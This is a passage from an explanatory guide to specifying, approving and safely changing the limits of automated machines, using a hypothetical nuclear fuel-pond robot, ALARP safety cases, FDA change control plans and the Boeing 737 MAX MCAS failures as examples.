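A monitor can follow its rule exactly and still fail if its measurements are wrong. If the delivery robot's scanner overestimates the gap by 0.2 metres, perhaps because of a glass door, the monitor brakes when the true gap is 0.25 metres instead of 0.45, and the robot hits the door at about 0.3 metres a second. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft collided with the satellite it was supposed to approach. Investigators found that its estimates of its distance and speed were wrong, which kept it from taking effective action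 to avoid the collision. A second sensor of a different kind helps, as long as the specification states what the machine does when the two disagree.

The limit itself can be wrong. On a freshly mopped floor the robot might brake only half as hard, and would then hit an obstacle at just under 0.3 metres a second, even with perfect sensors. The stopping condition also assumes that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the gap would have to be 2.25 metres rather than 0.45.

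McGee's crash involved a different kind of limit, on what the system treated as an obstacle. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 78 metres to stop. The manual gave the collision-warning system a range of up to 160 metres, which would have left enough room. But Tesla explained that such systems were then designed to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and the Chevrolet was parked side-on, off the road. Other software did detect the Chevrolet, but it was gathering data for future features and was not connected to the brakes.

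Finally, the back-up may have nowhere safe to take the machine. A robot in a corridor can brake, but a satellite can't stop. The STARS engineers therefore required paths on which a satellite that lost its thrusters would drift without hitting the one it was inspecting. They also identified elliptical paths around the inspected satellite where the other could wait without using fuel. Keeping these options available means the network can't use some quicker routes.

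Designers of ground vehicles may have to make similar sacrifices. If the hospital's driverless shuttle stops wherever its monitor triggers, it could block the ambulance entrance. Its route would need marked stopping places, and the monitor would have to trigger early enough for the shuttle to reach one.

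## Get the specification approved, and change it safely

Someone outside the design team usually has to agree that a machine's limits are right before it starts work. In the British nuclear industry, the company that runs the site presents a safety case to the regulator. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The specification sets out what the automation does, and the safety case explains why that is safe enough. Both may need revising when the software is updated, a sensor ages or the owner wants the machine to do more.

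### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the painkiller pump stops within two seconds of losing its sensor signal". The evidence might be 300 tests in which the pump did this. The argument explains why the tests support the claim, for example because they used the same software as the ward and the sensor came loose as it does on real patients. If the testers pulled out a plug 300 times instead, they learned little about a sensor that slides slowly off a sweating patient. Without the argument, a reader can't tell which kind of test they ran.

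ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which reports on trial discussions between regulators and nuclear companies, centres its framework on three claims: the requirements are clear enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. A good specification does much to support the first claim. The third is the easiest to neglect because nobody can test it on the day of approval.

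The company that wants approval writes the safety case, so it may look only for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Preparing the safety case had not led anyone to look hard enough for the fault.

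British nuclear practice guards against this by requiring two kinds of evidence for safety systems, which *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) calls "legs". The developer shows that it controlled the design and testing properly. Independent checkers then examine the test programme and the finished software on its final hardware. Reviewers could also ask what would make each claim false, and whether anyone has looked for it.

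### As low as reasonably practicable

"Acceptably safe" has a legal meaning in Britain. Employers must reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A measure is therefore still required if its burden only somewhat outweighs its benefit. Some risks are unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, however difficult or expensive they would be to reduce.

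A company normally shows that it has met the standard by following established good practice. According to Anderson and Dennis, it should weigh costs against benefits only where no such practice fits. This is difficult for new kinds of automation, which have little established practice to follow. *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, official guidance for the nuclear industry, acknowledges companies' complaints that ALARP can be hard to demonstrate and that the uncertainty may add cost and delay.

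Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, describes three ways to justify a component that nobody can prove reliable. The company can show that the component's failures would do no harm, that something else would prevent the harm, or that the component removes greater risks than it adds. A real system may need all three, for different hazards.

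### A robot in a fuel pond

Anderson and Dennis wrote a safety case for an imaginary robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond to help with its clean-up. The pond holds spent reactor fuel under more than ten metres of water. They based the robot loosely on a floating vehicle called Lilypad. They gave it machine learning to interpret camera images, as well as written rules.

Anderson and Dennis assumed that an earlier study had compared the options and found an autonomous robot necessary. A real company would have to make that comparison itself and include a remotely controlled robot, which is a strong alternative in a pond. They would let the company count the long-term benefits of trying out a prototype, even if another option suited the immediate job better.

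A specification for the robot might look like this. Anderson and Dennis did not write one in this form, and the details marked "invented" are only illustrations.

| Entry | The pond robot |
|---|---|
| Function | Surveys the pond to help plan its clean-up |
| Conditions | One named pond, with no fuel on the move (invented); speed up to 0.2 m/s (invented); hydrogen below the alarm level (invented) |
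| Authority | Steers itself between survey points (invented); may not pick anything up (invented); a separate contact guard may cut propeller power without anyone's consent |
| The person's role | Starts each survey, follows it on a screen and decides whether to restart after a stop (invented) |
| Behaviour at the limit | On contact, the propellers lose power; a crew can pull the robot in by a line (invented) |
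| Evidence | The safety case, including 300 contact tests without a failure (invented) |

The fifth entry is still incomplete because it covers contact but not a hydrogen alarm. Hydrogen can collect at the surface of such ponds and explode, so a robot that kept its motors running after an alarm might ignite the gas. A real specification would need a response for each condition.

Dennis also helped write *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a British white paper on hazardous environments whose other contributors included people from ONR. It recommends defining each task by its expected inputs and outputs, its steps and the ways it could fail. It also recommends that developers trace every requirement through the design into the finished system. For the pond robot, an engineer should be able to start from the speed limit and find the hazard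 that justifies it, the code that enforces it and the tests that depend on it. Recording these links takes effort at first but saves much more when someone wants to change the limit.

The white paper also treats purely ethical harm as a hazard. A camera that surveys the pond may also record the people working beside it, and the white paper says a robot's monitoring must not become surveillance of its operators.

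### Contact whiskers

Anderson and Dennis analyse one hazard, a collision with the pond's structure or contents. They estimate from experience of such ponds that a collision would cause a radiation dose of less than 2 millisieverts (mSv). For comparison, the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources, and the legal limit for nuclear workers is 20 mSv a year. The estimate determines how strong the defences must be, so a real site would have to make its own estimate.

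Their simpler defence is a ring of stiff whiskers around the robot. When one touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The guard contains no software and shares no sensors with the navigation system.

The robot keeps moving for a short time after the whiskers touch something. Suppose the switch and relay take 0.1 seconds to cut the power, and the water then slows the robot at 0.1 metres per second squared. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot travels 2 centimetres before the power goes off and another 20 centimetres afterwards (0.2² ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 0.2 metres). The whiskers therefore have to reach more than 22 centimetres beyond the hull. These numbers are invented, but in any real design the whisker length needed would similarly depend on the robot's top speed.

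Because the guard is so simple, engineers can predict what it will do and estimate how often it will fail. If it works in 300 realistic tests out of 300, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 contacts. If the navigation system would otherwise hit something five times a year, a guard that fails once in 100 contacts would reduce that to about once in 20 years. At no more than 2 mSv per collision, the average dose would fall from up to 10 mSv a year to at most 0.1 mSv. That reduction clearly justifies a few switches and a relay, so ALARP requires them or something at least as good.

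The calculation still depends on the navigation system, because someone has to justify the figure of five contacts a year. Anderson and Dennis therefore require a minimal claim about how often the robot will trigger the guard. Frequent contact would wear out the switches and might lead operators to ignore or disable them, as the F-16 pilots did with their ground warnings.

### A controller that can steer away

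The whiskers are crude, because the robot has to touch something before it reacts, and then it loses all power. A person who saw a wall ahead would steer round it or back away. If the robot drifts into a corner, someone may have to retrieve it, which brings people closer to the pond the robot was meant to keep them away from.

The more ambitious defence lets the robot avoid the obstacle. A machine-learning classifier checks the camera images for obstacles, and a separate sensor, such as an ultrasonic or laser scanner with conventional software, checks for them independently. If either one detects an obstacle (one-out-of-two voting), a rule-based controller chooses how to avoid it.

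Suppose the sensor misses one obstacle in 100 and the classifier misses one in ten. The classifier can add a warning but cannot cancel the sensor's. If the two make unrelated mistakes, both miss only one obstacle in 1,000. But Anderson and Dennis think nobody can yet make a reliability claim for the classifier, so the safety case could rely only on the sensor's one in 100.

More warnings also mean more needless manoeuvres. If the classifier mistakes a reflection for a wall, the robot may turn to avoid it and head towards a real obstacle. The choice of manoeuvre therefore needs as much scrutiny as the detection. The controller follows written rules, so engineers can use a model checker to search its possible decisions for unsafe ones. If the avoiding action took too long, a timer would cut the propellers' power, as the whiskers do.

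Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that a site could use the whiskers immediately. They thought the controller would have to wait for better tools, though they did not think the method was at fault. The software they had in mind for checking the controller's rules was academic and depended on Java, whereas they wanted a programming language and operating system designed for safety-critical, real-time work. They also knew of no tool that could check both the program and its timing.

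The safety benefit alone might not justify the cost of adding the controller to the whiskers. On the invented figures, with the whiskers already in place, the controller could remove at most 0.1 mSv a year. The better reason to develop it is that a robot able to steer round obstacles would finish more surveys and need fewer rescues.

### What has changed since 2023

ONR and the Environment Agency's 2023 report *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes trials in which regulators and companies discussed a robot arm handling highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox. The group did not think it possible to put a reliability figure on the AI component. The main engineering change they identified for autonomous operation was a box strong enough to withstand any force the arm could apply in a fault. Like the whiskers, the box protects people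 without anyone having to predict what the software will do. Mulvana et al. (2024) contributed a safety case for such a glovebox to the trials.

ONR's next trials, which ended in March 2026, covered more detailed proposals from companies. In one, software would sort X-ray images of welds into cleared and defective. A radiographer would check every image with a defect serious enough to need action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target was the industry's existing standard, a 90% chance of detecting such a defect, shown with 95% confidence.

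A developer could meet that standard by showing that the software detects 29 serious defects out of 29, since software with only a 90% detection rate would do so less than 5% of the time. If the software missed one, it would need to detect 45 out of 46. Good manufacturers produce few serious defects, so even 46 realistic examples may be hard to collect. ONR suggests considering synthetic images or data from other uses, but the developer would then have to argue that these resemble the welds the software will inspect.

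ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation, but it stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position. In a report from the same spring, Adelard is more cautious about AI components. It considers it currently infeasible to make one as reliable as conventional software, but thinks companies can still use one if the rest of the system limits the harm. One of its examples is a robot confined to an area where it cannot cause a hazard.

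The case for simple guards around learned software has therefore grown stronger since 2023. The weld and waste trials covered learned image analysis, so they do not show whether the tools for checking a rule-based controller are ready for a nuclear site.

### Robots already at work

British nuclear sites use robots, but people still control many of them. At Sellafield, in north-west England, remotely operated vehicles have mapped and cleaned ponds and handled their contents, according to Sellafield Ltd's *Sellafield Technology Radar*. The site has also introduced Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in stages. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes a three-day trial in 2021, a first inspection of a highly radioactive area in 2023–24, and an operator controlling the robot from outside the site in 2025. The company plans to make the robots part of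 routine work.

Workers at Sellafield take hundreds of swabs to check for radioactive contamination. Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* reports a trial of a swabbing tool on a four-legged robot in an area containing radioactive material. The company thinks the trial shows that robots could help with these routine checks, so that fewer people need to enter potentially hazardous areas.

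Autonomous pond robots have a shorter record. The Engineer's *A2I2 underwater survey robot thrives in the deep end* reports that a robot from the project that produced Lilypad moved by itself, avoided collisions and found objects on the bottom, but this was in a test tank. University researchers have also used a small autonomous surface vehicle in an active spent fuel pool. In April 2024, ONR stated that nobody in the civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to deliver a critical safety or security function.

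Some obstacles to automation turned out to be misunderstandings. Drones are now routine at Sellafield, where they save people from working at height. Paolo Picca, ONR's robotics lead there, recalls in World Nuclear News' *Dive team enters Sellafield pond* that talks with the company overcame "a number of perceived blockers". A company that thinks a rule prevents automation should therefore ask the regulator before abandoning the idea.

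### What to monitor after approval

An approved system and its surroundings can change even if nobody modifies the system. A motor ages, a lamp fades, or the clean-up stirs up sediment and clouds the pond water. Learned software is especially sensitive to such changes because it works best on inputs like those in its training data.

For the pond robot, the most useful thing to monitor is how often the whiskers cut the power, since the safety case assumed no more than five times a year. If the number rose to 50 a year, the whiskers might still prevent 99% of collisions, but the robot would have one every two years instead of every 20. A manager who looked only at collisions might not notice the problem for a long time. The specification should therefore state how many power cuts trigger a review, and who has the authority to suspend surveys.

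Operators should also record when the classifier and the sensor disagree, how often people restart the robot after a stop, and whether the light and water still match the training images. A recommendation from the 2023 trials was to lock the software so that it cannot keep learning during use. Participants thought continuous learning might be acceptable in an aid with no safety role, but was unlikely to be justifiable for safe operation.

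Engineers who update learned software can't assume the effects will be local. According to Adelard, it is relatively easy to show that a fix to conventional software doesn't affect the rest of it, but retraining a model may introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change. ONR advises companies to match the amount of retesting to the effect of the change, because not every change requires a full retest.

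A system's design largely determines how much retesting a change needs. If engineers retrain the pond robot's classifier, they must test it again thoroughly and check how often the robot now touches things. They do not need to repeat the 300 whisker tests, because the whiskers work independently of the classifier. If the classifier were the only protection against collisions, engineers would have to review the whole safety case again after every retraining.

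### What justifies a wider boundary

ONR expects companies to begin with stricter controls when they are unsure how reliable an AI component is, and to relax the ones that experience shows are unnecessary. For example, two people might watch every survey for the first year and one person after that. A company can relax controls this way only if it designed the system to allow the change and recorded the right data from the start.

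Experience counts only for the conditions in which the company gained it. If the robot surveys a clear pond for 300 hours without touching anything, the site can be 95% confident that the robot would touch something there less than once per 100 hours. That result is little evidence about how it would perform in a cloudy pond next door. One conclusion of the 2023 trials was that a company moving an AI system to a new operation should assume that the system's existing training data are no longer adequate. The company could run the software in the new pond while a person steers, compare the software's choices with the person's, and hand over control only after the software meets a standard set in advance.

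A change that looks smaller may need more work. Suppose the site wants to double the robot's speed to 0.4 metres per second so that each survey takes half as long. This changes one number in the specification's conditions entry. But the robot would travel 84 centimetres after a whisker touched the wall, so whiskers made for the old speed would no longer prevent a collision. The 300 tests on file would no longer apply either. An engineer who had traced the speed limit to the whisker design would discover this in minutes.

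Too much caution is also harmful. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) attributes part of the nuclear industry's expense and delay to a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". The British government accepted all the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. A regulator that refuses to widen a boundary may leave workers doing a dangerous job by hand, but nobody is likely to blame it for their radiation dose. Agreeing in advance what evidence would justify a wider boundary also helps with this problem, because the regulator then has to explain refusals as well as approvals.

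### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the FDA can approve certain changes to a medical device in advance. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI two years later. A manufacturer that follows an approved "predetermined change control plan" doesn't have to apply again for each change the plan covers.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. The device should stay within its intended use.

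Suppose the painkiller pump's software was trained to detect dangerously slow breathing from the chest sensor's signal. The manufacturer wants to retrain it every year on new recordings so that the pump makes fewer unnecessary pauses.

| Proposed change | Could the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new recordings from adult wards | Yes, if the new version passes the agreed tests |
| Accepting a second model of chest sensor | Yes, if the plan names the sensor and the tests for it |
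| Use on children | No, because it changes the intended use |
| Restarting the drug without a nurse | No, because it gives the pump a new and riskier function |

The plan might require every new version to detect at least 291 of 300 recorded episodes of slow breathing, as the original did. Suppose a new version detects 288 but cuts needless pauses from six a night to two. This may be a good trade, since nurses are less likely to switch off a pump that bothers them less. But the version fails the agreed test, so the manufacturer would have to improve it or ask the FDA to review the trade.

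A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes an intensive-care alarm whose manufacturer had planned only to reduce false alarms. If the retrained software could also predict a patient's decline 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer would need a new review before claiming this ability. An improvement like this can take a device outside its plan because doctors would use its warnings differently.

These plans can let small losses add up. If each version may detect one percentage point fewer episodes than the last, ten updates could lower detection by ten points without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. Because the manufacturer runs the tests itself, a hospital should ask for the results and keep the right to refuse an update. The hospital also needs to tell nurses when the pump's behaviour changes.

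### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of widening a machine's authority without fully updating the safety analysis. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

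Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. The system acted only when sensors measured both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and strong g-forces. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser had to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the g-force condition, which left MCAS relying on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow.

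*The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still used the 0.6-degree figure. Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing had not documented its updated analysis in that document, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. The limit also understated what the system could do, because MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees five seconds after a pilot corrected the nose if the sensor still gave a high reading.

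Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have turned about 1.1 degrees by then, or the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten seconds. A congressional inquiry found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

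Airline pilots had even less chance of recognising the problem because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. The FAA agreed to the omission in 2016, when its officials responsible for pilot training believed MCAS activated only in rare high-speed conditions. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March after another false reading.

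Pilots had a procedure that could stop MCAS. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the same fault occurred and the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Recovery was therefore possible, but Boeing's safety analysis depended on ordinary crews recovering reliably, amid several other alarms, from the actions of a system nobody had told them about.

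If Boeing had written a six-entry specification for MCAS, the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would have changed the authority entry, and Boeing should then have reviewed most of the other entries again.

| Entry | Question raised by the change |
|---|---|
| Conditions | What could go wrong now that the system also works in ordinary low-speed flight? |
| Authority | How far can it move the stabiliser if it acts repeatedly? |
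| The person's role | How quickly will pilots recognise a false activation, and what must they know? |
| Behaviour at the limit | What happens if the airflow sensor is wrong? |
| Evidence | Which analyses and tests still assume 0.6 degrees? |

The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator for an MCAS failure.
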